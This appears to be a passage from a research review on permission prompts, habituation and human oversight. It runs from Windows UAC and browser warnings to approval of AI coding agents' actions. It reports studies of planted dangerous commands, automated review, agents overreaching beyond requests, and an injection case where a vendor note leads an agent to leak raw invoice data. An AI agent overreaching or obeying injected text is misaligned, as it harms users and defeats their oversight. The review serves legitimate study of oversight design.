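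The gap may also be somewhat inflated, because a message that flips, pulses or spins differently each day might well make people suspect that the study is about the message. When the researchers asked afterwards, every student in the group with changing messages had noticed the changes.

Students could not turn the messages off. If they were sick of them, they could only click through or leave the study, and 32 of the original 134 had dropped out by about the halfway point. This is weak evidence about the prompts, because people have many reasons to quit a daily chore. But if the students who found the messages most irritating were among those who left, the published figures would understate the decline. Participants in the pop-up and scanner experiments could not turn the prompts off either. To test the second link, that frequent prompts lead people to switch them off, an experiment would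 have to offer a working equivalent of bypass mode and vary how many prompts people saw.

### Dialogs that look alike

People may also respond out of habit to a dialog they have never seen before. In a 2010 field experiment, *Trained to Accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell tested different designs of a consent dialog on users of an online anonymity tool. According to a summary by Busse and colleagues, users were more likely to agree when the dialog looked like a typical software license agreement. Böhme and Köpsell interpreted this to mean that people had learned to accept license agreements automatically, and that the response "seems to spill over" to more important questions about safety and privacy.

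The experiment used real users, which is a considerable strength. But Böhme and Köpsell varied how the dialog looked, not how many license agreements people had seen, so it is an inference that past agreements trained people to accept. People might also accept a dialog styled like a license more often because it looks official, or because they assume the program won't run otherwise.

In a 2019 experiment by Vance and colleagues, 600 people sorted pictures of Batman, and the number of routine notifications they saw before a security message varied. A request for the user's location looked most like the routine notifications. About 25% of people allowed it when they had seen no notifications, and 46% did so after fourteen. For a request to install a browser add-on, which looked somewhat less similar, the share rose from 25% to 39%, which was barely statistically significant. Responses to two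 messages that looked quite different, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, did not change significantly.

The task took about five minutes and the notifications only reported the person's score, but that was enough training to produce the kind of spillover that Böhme and Köpsell had suspected.

### Habituation measured and habituation assumed

Many papers attribute ignored warnings to habituation without having measured it. In 2018, Vance and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier experiments and classified seven as having only inferred habituation. The other four were the two pop-up studies and two that measured attention with brain scans or eye tracking.

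The inferences about habituation vary in quality. Krol and colleagues (2012) found that 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those said afterwards that they did so because they saw warnings every day. Habituation is a plausible explanation, but seeing warnings every day could just as well have led them to decide that warnings are useless. Egelman and colleagues (2008) found that people who recognized a warning from before were more likely to disregard it. Experienced web users might be both more likely to recognize a warning and more confident that they can handle the risk, which would produce the correlation without any habituation.

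Sotirakopoulos and colleagues (2011) found that people ignored several different browser warnings about equally, and attributed this to habituation. But according to Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, many of the participants who ignored a warning said they did so because they were in a laboratory. A similar problem affects a 2007 online banking experiment by Schechter and colleagues, which showed participants increasingly alarming clues that something was wrong. Two-thirds of those playing a role ignored every clue, but only a third of those using their own passwords did. Later papers cite this experiment as evidence of habituation, although the difference between the two groups has more to do with what they stood to lose.

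Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) came closer to a test by randomizing the positions of the dialog's answer buttons. People then ignored warnings less often in risky situations, which the researchers attributed to reduced habituation. But moving the buttons also interrupts the habit of clicking in the same place, so the experiment doesn't show whether people had stopped noticing the warnings or had only learned to answer them too fast.

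## Experiments on people approving the actions of AI agents

Students in the app-store experiment still refused most risky apps after three weeks. Professional testers doing coding work did far worse from the start, according to a study Anthropic published in August 2026 when it announced a new default for Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

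The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that automated review blocked 800 commands the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that automated review allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated review blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
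| Automated review allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the model stopped alone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it easy to believe that automated review beats constant confirmation, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through.

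A reviewer who refuses everything catches 100% of threats, so a high catch rate doesn't by itself show good judgment. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the model refused in this study. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports both missed threats and blocked safe commands for a browser game in which players allow or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, a routine command for deleting old build files, 45% of the time.

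The testers also had little reason to care. The project wasn't theirs, and a destructive command would only have wrecked an environment made for the study. By Herley's reasoning, approving without reading may have been sensible. Knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful, or it could have reassured them that nothing bad would happen, as it apparently did for people who ignored browser warnings because they were in a laboratory. Developers with their own files at stake would probably refuse more than 13.6%, though it's hard to guess how much more.

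People can recognize many dangerous commands when they are looking for them. Across 409,000 decisions in Wauters's game, the average player missed about a third of the threats, while Anthropic's testers missed 86%. The players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw. The comparison is rough because the commands differed and people who seek out a game about agent security probably know more than most. But it suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the testers' main problem.

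Anthropic had an interest in the result, which supports its decision to make automated review the default on several of its plans a week after it published the study. The post describes the commands only as "clearly dangerous", so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It calls the participants professional testers in the text but "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison quotes, so their experience with coding agents is unclear.

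### Why refusals fell during a session

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence that people pay less attention to a coding agent's prompts as they see more of them, as habituation theory predicts.

How to interpret the result depends heavily on which testers saw the command late. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did, and few testers quit before that moment, the late group resembled the early group except for having seen more prompts. Without random timing, the late group may have contained more people who approve quickly, because a tester who spends two seconds on each prompt reaches the fiftieth much sooner than one who spends ten, and the slower tester may never reach it.

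Wauters noticed the same problem in the game, where players who read for longer saw fewer commands. Grouping players by how many commands they completed reduces the problem. In every group, players missed fewer threats after the first few commands, then more toward the end. But time was running out by then, so they may have been hurrying to fit in a few more commands.

Random timing would show that something earlier in the session caused the fall, but not that the cause was habituation. The fall could also come from tiredness, eagerness to finish, or reasoned neglect, in which people infer from fifty harmless prompts that the next one is probably harmless.

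*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests detecting fading oversight by planting known errors, as Anthropic did, or by checking whether people spend less and less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same. The paper treats a missed error as direct evidence of degraded judgement, but a single miss can't show that judgement was ever better. Review times would have been useful in Anthropic's study, although people speed up both when they have habituated and when they have decided not to read.

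The fall in refusals, whatever its cause, explains only a small part of the testers' poor performance. If all 1,053 testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and more than 870 would still have gone through. In the pop-up experiments, most people also missed the new instruction after a single routine dialog.

Asking less often should therefore help less than the earlier example suggested. In that example, an agent takes 200 actions, two of them dangerous. A user who answers 200 prompts and catches 5% of the dangerous actions stops an average of 0.1 of them. If the user instead answers ten prompts, one of them for a dangerous action, and the catch rate rises to 17%, the average increases to only 0.17, far below the 0.8 in the original example.

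Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, studied this trade-off with a simulated approver rather than people. The approver catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With the limit set at 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the approver reviewed every action, and 42% when it reviewed 64% of actions. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue. The simulation also assumes that a fresh approver never errs, so reducing the number of reviews can preserve much more attention than Anthropic's testers seem to have had to begin with.

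### Fewer prompts without more refusals

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people decide better when an agent asks them less. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, errands and travel. Most took about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

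One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. For another 44, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand. The assistant carried out 8 without asking and prompted for the other 10, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five routine actions fell outside these four categories and ran without a prompt.

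| Permission design | Prompts per person | Share of prompts that were overreach | Overreach prompts approved | Overreach blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 39% | 40% | 60% |
| Automated review, asking when unsure | 10.0 | 70% | 46% | 54% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, the share of overreach blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people with standing rules than among people who answered every prompt (95% interval 8 to 32 points). The standing-rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

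The standing rules themselves let little overreach through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreach prompted them for approval. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a "never" rule for reading private information would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that rule.

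The approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" for an action did not see its prompt, which may have left the more permissive people to answer it. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone in the standing-rules group who saw no prompt is counted as having refused, a larger share of that group than of either other group approved each of the 7 actions, although the margin is tiny for a call to the airport. Yan also added 19 people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Without them, the gap between that group and the group that answered every prompt was 25 points, slightly larger than with them.

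These results count against the idea that fewer prompts are enough to restore attention. Habituation and reasoned neglect both predict more attention here, because there were fewer prompts and a larger share of them deserved it. The group with automated review is the cleaner test, because everyone in it saw prompts for all 7 overreach actions and knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Even so, they approved slightly more of those actions than people who answered 18 prompts.

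People spent longer on each decision with automated review. Dividing Yan's average times by the number of prompts gives about 12 seconds per prompt with automated review and 8 seconds when people answered every prompt. Some of the difference must be because the model had already handled the easiest cases. The extra time did not lead to more refusals.

However, eighteen prompts in a few minutes may not have tired anyone, so there may have been little fatigue to relieve. A developer whose prompts fall from 200 a day to 20 might respond differently. People who approved overreach were also not necessarily careless. Some may have been happy to get $12 travel insurance, and 88% of those who answered every prompt allowed the call to the airport.

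Carelessness is a more natural explanation when people approve something they had said they would never want. Before the day began, participants judged examples of similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the later overreach prompts matched an example that the same person had answered with "never", and people approved 24 of those prompts. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, and Yan's data can't distinguish this from inattention. Participants in all three groups reported high control over the assistant, so they probably would not have noticed the difference in protection themselves.

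### What the prompt shows

A prompt may leave out what the command will do, and it may also leave out what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

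Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens. Twenty volunteers used each screen and made 12 decisions apiece, for a total of 960. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. The simplest screen briefly described the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one sentence, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows.

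| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with the combined effect stated | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 seconds |

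Better information seems to help a good deal. Between the simplest screen and the last one, unsafe approvals fell by 37 and legitimate approvals by only 7, so people weren't just refusing more of everything. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 points in favor of the new arrangement, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in its favor to 3.8 against. With either of these two screens, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps.

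The better screens also took twice as long to use. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take nearly two hours, and 20 would take 11 minutes. A prompt that explains the danger is practical only if the agent asks rarely. This is a stronger argument for fewer prompts than any effect on attention in Yan's study. Hossain and colleagues also warn that half the requests in their experiment were malicious, unlike in real use, and that habituation may become the main risk when violations are rare.

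The extra information helps only if people read it. The most-missed threat in Wauters's game was `npm run analyze`, which 65% of players approved even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script would send data to an outside server. Across three such commands, players missed 52.5% of the threats, compared with 28.4% for other attacks meant to steal data or run malicious code. Hossain's volunteers had more time and were apparently willing to use it.

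*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment in which 36 people reviewed a coding agent's finished work instead of its permission prompts. They often missed defects that the automatic checks had also missed, and felt confident as they did so, but they readily noticed faulty work when a check visibly failed. A prompt for a dangerous command usually has no visible sign of failure, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

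### Permissions that last but have limits

A user who saves a rule allowing a file-search tool, so that an agent can search a sales folder, may also be allowing the agent to search the whole home directory. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and offers the user narrower rules, such as allowing searches only within the sales folder. Actions within that limit then run without a prompt, and ConLeash prompts the user again if the agent attempts anything outside it.

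Using recorded agent sessions, sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow". With ConLeash, 46.3% of their decisions granted a lasting permission, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. These permissions let 41.9% of the agent's tool calls run without a new prompt, and 15 of the 16 people preferred ConLeash. The trial was small, though, and a researcher moderated each session by video call, which may have encouraged favorable ratings.

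People evidently like limited permissions and use them, but it is less clear that they make better decisions when the agent reaches the limit. In one recorded session, the agent fixes a bug as requested, then reads a secret key outside the project, and ConLeash prompts the user. The published behavioral results count how often people granted lasting permissions, not how often they refused requests like this one. In Yan's study, people with standing rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about.

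Li and colleagues also report that, in a benchmark of 984 scripted sessions, ConLeash caught 99.4% of the actions that should have triggered a prompt or a block. The benchmark used simulated users whose consent decisions were fixed in advance, so the figure measures whether ConLeash intervened at the right moments, not how a person would have answered.

ConLeash can also block actions without asking, based on prohibitions that users write in plain language, such as "never send the w2 file to others" (a W-2 is an American tax form). It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that the 16 participants wrote. However, the tasks required participants to write prohibitions. When Yan gave people a choice, only 16 of 140 rules were "never" rules.

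Unlike participants in the experiments on warnings, people in the ConLeash trial could reduce the number of prompts by choosing "Always allow". Before the trial, 13 of the 16 said they used that option simply to make prompts go away, yet with the ordinary prompt they chose it in only 13.3% of decisions. Perhaps they were more careful with a researcher watching, or perhaps three short tasks didn't produce enough prompts to annoy them. Li and colleagues didn't vary the number of prompts, so their trial can't show whether people would have chosen "Always allow" more often if they had seen more prompts.

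## Usage data from Windows, browsers and phones

Windows Vista is the closest precedent for bypass mode because it gave millions of people a permission prompt that many of them hated and a setting to turn it off. Usage data from Vista, browsers and phones come from people using their own devices, with their own files and passwords at risk. Most of these data don't come from controlled experiments, so they show what people did more clearly than why they did it.

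### User Account Control

Before Windows Vista reached consumers in 2007, most people used Windows through an administrator account, so any program they started could change the whole system. Vista's User Account Control (UAC) gave each administrator two sets of privileges. Programs ran with the ordinary set, and when a program needed the full set, Windows switched to a protected screen and asked for approval. An administrator only had to click, while someone with a standard account had to enter an administrator's password. Microsoft's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* describes the feature as an attempt to let more people work without administrator rights.

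People wanted to turn off User Account Control even before Windows Vista was released. In June 2006, Jesper Johansson, a security strategist at Microsoft, admitted that the test version prompted too often but pleaded with testers to leave the feature on, as Naraine reported in *Microsoft's Plea* (2006).

Fathi, the Microsoft vice president responsible for the core of Windows, published *User Account Control* in 2008. It gives figures from customers who had agreed to share their data.

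| | Early Vista | Vista in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Prompts approved by home administrators | 89% | 91% |

People did not become more selective as prompts became rarer. If Vista had dropped a third of its prompts, all of which people would have approved, the approval rate would have fallen from 89% to about 84%, but it rose slightly. The comparison is loose because Microsoft counted sessions with prompts, not individual prompts, but it fits Yan's finding that people who answered fewer prompts approved just as much overreach.

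Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit. The approval rate can't confirm this, because many prompts were about something the user had just chosen to do. One customer complained about having to confirm what they had "just told the computer to do". People who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to confirm it twice, first in the browser's security dialog and then in a UAC prompt.

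A laboratory test gives better evidence that people weren't taking in the prompts. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. When Microsoft tested new designs that showed where a file came from and had a clearer question, 83% could explain the prompt. The wording, which Fathi admitted was hard to decipher, was therefore probably much of the problem. But the new designs were also unfamiliar, and habituation theory predicts that some of the extra attention would fade.

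### How many people turned it off

Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) reports that UAC was on in 88% of consumer sessions, up from 84%. A Microsoft employee had checked 9 million user sessions from the last three months of 2007 after the editor of the magazine *Maximum PC* wrote in early 2008 that UAC was so annoying that most users turned it off "after mere moments".

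People approved about nine prompts in ten, but only about one session in eight ran with UAC off. Approving almost everything evidently doesn't lead most people to turn prompts off, at least when prompts are as rare as they were in Vista. Even in Vista's early months, half of all sessions had no prompts. Clicking through one took a second or two, and Fathi himself said the setting that disabled UAC was hard to find. A developer who gets dozens of prompts a day has more reason to remove them and can do so with a single flag.

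Vista was still spreading, and every new computer came with UAC enabled, so the rise from 84% to 88% doesn't show that people turned it back on. It is also unclear from the figures why the others had turned it off. Fathi mentions only that they included some "power users", and developers are more like that group than like the average Vista customer.

Jon DeVaan, another senior Microsoft executive, said that people became annoyed when they had to deal with more than two prompts in a day, according to HITB's *Microsoft cites 'click fatigue' for Windows 7 security change* (2009). This supports the idea that frequent prompts annoy people. But Microsoft's published figures don't show whether people who saw more prompts were more likely to disable UAC, which is the evidence needed for the second link, from frequent prompts to removing them.

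It is hard to tell how much harm turning off UAC caused. Computerworld's *Users turning off UAC put their PCs at risk, says Microsoft* reports that UAC was off on nearly 23% of the PCs that Microsoft found infected with certain dangerous malware on one day. That is almost twice the 12% of sessions without UAC in 2007, but the two figures come from different dates. Some malware also disables UAC itself, so the infection may have come first.

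UAC gave some protection even to people who approved every prompt unread. While it was on, the word processor and the browser ran without administrator privileges, so an attacker who took over the browser didn't automatically control the system. Turning UAC off removed this limit along with the prompts. A coding agent's sandbox can keep a similar limit in place when the prompts are off.

### Windows 7 and the pressure on software makers

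Windows 7, the next version, offered four levels of prompting in place of Vista's on-off choice. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* lists them:

- prompt for every system change, as Vista did;
- prompt only when a program tries to make changes, and not when users change Windows settings themselves;
- the same, but without the protected screen;
- never prompt, which turns UAC off.

Microsoft made the second level the default and put a link to the settings in the prompt. This made it easier to turn UAC off, but also gave annoyed users a milder option.

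Before Windows 7 was released, Microsoft's Paul Cook said the company had removed prompts at 16 points and expected 29% fewer prompts than in Vista, according to Computerworld. This forecast came from beta and internal testing, not from customers' use after the release. Reducing the prompts also created a security problem. Critics argued that attackers could easily disable the new version of UAC, and Microsoft promised to change it before the final release.

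UAC also had a benefit even when nobody read the prompts. Many Windows programs required administrator privileges they didn't need. Under Vista, these programs triggered prompts that annoyed customers, which gave software makers a reason to rewrite them. OSnews called UAC a "pressure tool" for getting Microsoft's programmers and other software companies to write programs that work with limited privileges.

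The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%, which suggests that the pressure worked. The true effect may be smaller, because Fathi doesn't say whether the two counts cover equally long periods or the same number of computers. Sessions with prompts also became less common partly because people installed less software as their computers aged. Windows changed more slowly than other companies' programs. It caused about 40% of all prompts, and as those companies fixed their programs, the number of Windows prompts among the 50 most frequent rose from 17 to 29.

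A prompt with a high approval rate can therefore still be useful if the annoyance it causes leads someone else to fix the software. This effect is weaker with coding agents. When an agent asks to run `npm test`, the annoyed developer will blame the agent's maker, who can respond by making the agent ask less often. The test tool's maintainers have no reason to limit what the tool can do.

### Browser warnings that most people heeded

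*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during ordinary browsing. It measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the website. Many security experts at the time believed that users clicked through any browser warning, and the study tested that belief.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
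|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings in five of the six cases. They dismissed certificate warnings much more often than malware and phishing warnings, which broadly fits reasoned neglect. Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list that was almost always right, whereas most certificate errors came from harmless mistakes in setting up a website.

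People clicked through Chrome's certificate warnings three times as often as its malware warnings. Over about five weeks, browser installations that showed certificate warnings showed an average of 3.7 each, compared with 2.8 for malware warnings. These averages don't show how many warnings heavy users saw, and they leave out years of earlier browsing, but they make it unlikely that repetition in those weeks caused most of the gap.

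These figures are evidence that habituation isn't inevitable, since people can still heed a warning years after browsers introduce it. They don't show that repetition is harmless, because three warnings in five weeks is far fewer than participants in the pop-up experiments answered in five minutes.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 82% of the most common certificate errors, in which the browser doesn't trust whoever issued the certificate, but only 57% of errors about expired certificates. They clicked through half of the most common errors within about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Either habituation or experience could explain this pattern. Regular visitors to a site with an untrusted issuer see the error every time and learn to expect it, whereas an expired certificate usually affects a site that worked the day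 before.

Firefox users on Linux clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suggest that technical skill may make people more willing to take the risk. But Linux users heeded Chrome's malware warnings more often than Windows users did. Still, the phishing result gives no reason to expect that technical skill alone will make developers more careful with prompts.

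Later field studies also found that context mattered. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, reports that people's browsing history affected how often they ignored Chrome's malware warnings. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about warnings they had just seen. Users gave varied reasons for heeding or ignoring them, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The survey is good evidence that many people had reasons they could name, but weaker evidence against habituation, which people may not notice in themselves.

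### An experiment in asking less

Chrome originally remembered a user's decision to override a certificate warning only until the browser restarted, so people who regularly visited a misconfigured site saw the same warning again and again. For *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned users to versions of Chrome that remembered the decision for different lengths of time. After the experiment had run for three months, they recorded 1.6 million warnings over 28 days.

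| How long Chrome remembered an override | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until restart | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

The regret rate measures how often people heeded a warning they had previously overridden, when Chrome no longer stored their decision and showed the warning again. It is a rough measure, since someone might heed the second warning just because they no longer need the site.

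The increase from 56% to 75% could mean that people take warnings more seriously when they see fewer of them, or only that the longer memory removed warnings they would have overridden anyway. Suppose the original version shows 100 warnings, of which people heed 56 and override 44. If a longer memory removes 25 repeat warnings that people would have overridden, they heed 56 of the remaining 75, or about 75%, without paying any more attention. Weinberger and Felt don't separate the two effects, and express only the hope that fewer unnecessary warnings will increase people's confidence in the rest over time.

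The experiment shows that a browser can spare people many repeated questions by remembering their decisions for longer, but their mistakes then last longer too. Weinberger and Felt accepted an increase of at most five percentage points in the regret rate, so they chose to store decisions for one week. Chrome adopted that policy in September 2015, and people then heeded 72% of warnings.

An allow rule in a coding agent involves the same compromise, and many such rules never expire. Users also may not know how long their answer lasts. Several months after Chrome switched to storing decisions for one week, 58 of 100 people in an online survey thought their decision would last no longer than the browser session.

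Chrome users seemed much more careless than Firefox users in 2013, partly because Firefox remembered overrides permanently by default and Chrome did not. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times despite its warning. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and overrides one, a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person could see ten warnings and override nine, a rate of 90%. When Google later tried Firefox's exact warning design in Chrome, people still heeded it less often than in Firefox, which Weinberger and Felt attribute to the difference in how long the browsers remembered overrides. Approval rates for two coding agents could differ for the same reason if one lets users save broader or more lasting allow rules.

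### Android's move to asking at the time of use

Android phones originally listed all the permissions an app wanted before installation, and the user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. Vance and colleagues used such lists in their three-week app-store experiment. Someone who has not used the app yet may find it hard to judge whether a photo editor needs the microphone. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024) reports that several groups of researchers documented problems with this design.

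Starting with version 6.0, Android let apps request individual permissions while running, so people could refuse one and keep the app. Two later studies that Harbach summarizes found that people refused about 14% of requests for location, 14% to 16% for the camera and 26% to 30% for the microphone. In one of the studies, by Bonné and colleagues, 68% of those who allowed a request said they wanted a feature that needed the permission, while about 10% said they just wanted the prompt to go away.

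People were also more willing to allow a request if they understood it. In the other study, by Cao and colleagues, people refused requests half as often when the app gave a reason. The explanations may have helped people make better decisions, or may only have persuaded them by sounding plausible. A malicious app can also give a plausible explanation, as can a coding agent that has misunderstood its task.

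An app that asks for location access when the user opens a map may use that access again later in the background. Wijesekera and colleagues found that at least 80% of participants wanted to prevent at least one access to their data once they knew the context. Similarly, a coding agent may apply a saved allow rule in a situation the user didn't have in mind when approving it.

### When the habit is to ignore the prompt

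Websites constantly ask Chrome users for permission to send notifications, but these requests have one of the lowest approval rates of any permission prompt. This suggests that frequent prompting doesn't always train people to approve.

Harbach analyzed data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome over 28 days ending in June 2023. Notification prompts made up 51% of all permission prompts. The table separates prompts that appeared within five seconds of a click or keypress on the page from those that did not.

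| Website requests | Allowed without a recent click or keypress | Allowed after one |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 10% | 20% |
| Location | 9% | 27% |
| Microphone | 61% | 65% |
| Camera | 67% | 70% |

When notification prompts appeared without a recent click or keypress, people ignored 43% of them, closed another 37% without choosing, and denied 10%. These figures leave out the most unwelcome requests, because Chrome hides or plays down prompts that it predicts the user will refuse. Around the time of the study, this affected 41% of notification prompts.

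People most likely respond differently to notification and camera requests because of what they are trying to do. Someone who joins a video call wants the camera to work, while someone who opens a news article is rarely there to get notifications. Harbach's survey supports this explanation. People who allowed a request were more likely to see a benefit for themselves, and people who saw camera or microphone requests were more likely to be sure of the reason for the request.

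How easily people can continue without granting permission also matters. A notification prompt in desktop Chrome appears below the address bar and leaves the page usable, so people can ignore it and keep reading. Vista's prompts blocked everything else until the user answered, and refusing denied the program they had just opened the privileges it requested. Android's prompts appear in the middle of the screen and cover the app. People granted about 86% of Android location requests in one study, compared with 9% to 27% in desktop Chrome. Prompt design doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because people choose to install an app but may land on a website by accident.

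Habit can therefore strengthen either answer. Frequent prompts may lead people to answer without thinking, but which answer they give depends largely on whether they want what the program is offering and what happens if they refuse. Website visitors learn to refuse frequent prompts, but developers using coding agents learn to approve them because they asked for the work, most of the proposed commands contribute to it, and refusing one can stop the agent.

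Harbach's survey also suggests that many of these answers are deliberate. In the survey, 80% of people who denied a request and 73% of those who allowed one gave at least one reason that Harbach classed as rational, such as not needing the feature or not trusting the site. Only 6% of those who allowed a request said they wanted the prompt to go away, compared with 23% of those who denied one. But only about 1% of people who saw the survey invitation responded, and people who click by reflex may well invent a sensible reason afterwards.

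Prompts that people can ignore can also go unnoticed. Among survey respondents who had ignored one, 30% said they hadn't noticed it. Missing a notification request on a news site does little harm. If a coding agent asked for permission this quietly and treated silence as a refusal, it would reduce the risk of reflexive approval, but its user might return to find the job unfinished because they never saw the question.

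## Usage data from coding agents

People approved about nine in ten of Windows Vista's prompts, and about one Vista session in eight ran with the prompts off. Similar figures now exist for two coding agents, Claude Code and Kiro. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an approval rate in March 2026. Anthropic published a newer rate in August, along with figures on allow rules and bypass mode. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) covers one week of use of Kiro's command-line version.

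| Agent | Published | Figure | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | March 2026 | 93% approved | Permission prompts |
| Claude Code | August 2026 | 97% approved | Permission prompts |
| Claude Code | August 2026 | 39% rejected | Plans the agent presented for approval |
| Claude Code | August 2026, for June | 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users |
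| Claude Code | August 2026 | 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Users |
| Claude Code | August 2026 | 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions |
| Kiro | November 2026 | 15.8% came after a prompt | Tool calls in interactive command-line sessions |
| Kiro | November 2026 | 97.1% approved | Permission prompts in the same sessions |
| Kiro | November 2026 | 13.4% started with all tools trusted | The same sessions |

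All of these figures come from posts that introduce or promote automated review, and a high approval rate supports the case for it. The companies have the full records and chose which numbers to publish.

Kiro prompted for permission before about one in six tool calls. If that average includes sessions with all tools trusted, which have almost no prompts, the rate in the other sessions was higher, about 18% if all sessions were equally long. Codex prompts less often because of its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that 720 of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, about one in fourteen, would have stopped for a person under manual approval. They call this snapshot illustrative and don't say how often people approve such requests.

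Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes a journalist's two small tests of GitHub's Copilot under the default setting, in which the agent stopped for approval 9 times and 13 times. Users can choose for each session between that default, a setting called Bypass Approvals and a more independent one called Autopilot, but GitHub's announcement (2026) doesn't include figures on how many people choose each.

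### What a 97% approval rate can show

If 999 of 1,000 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and someone who approves everything unread approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, although only the perfect reviewer blocks the unsafe request.

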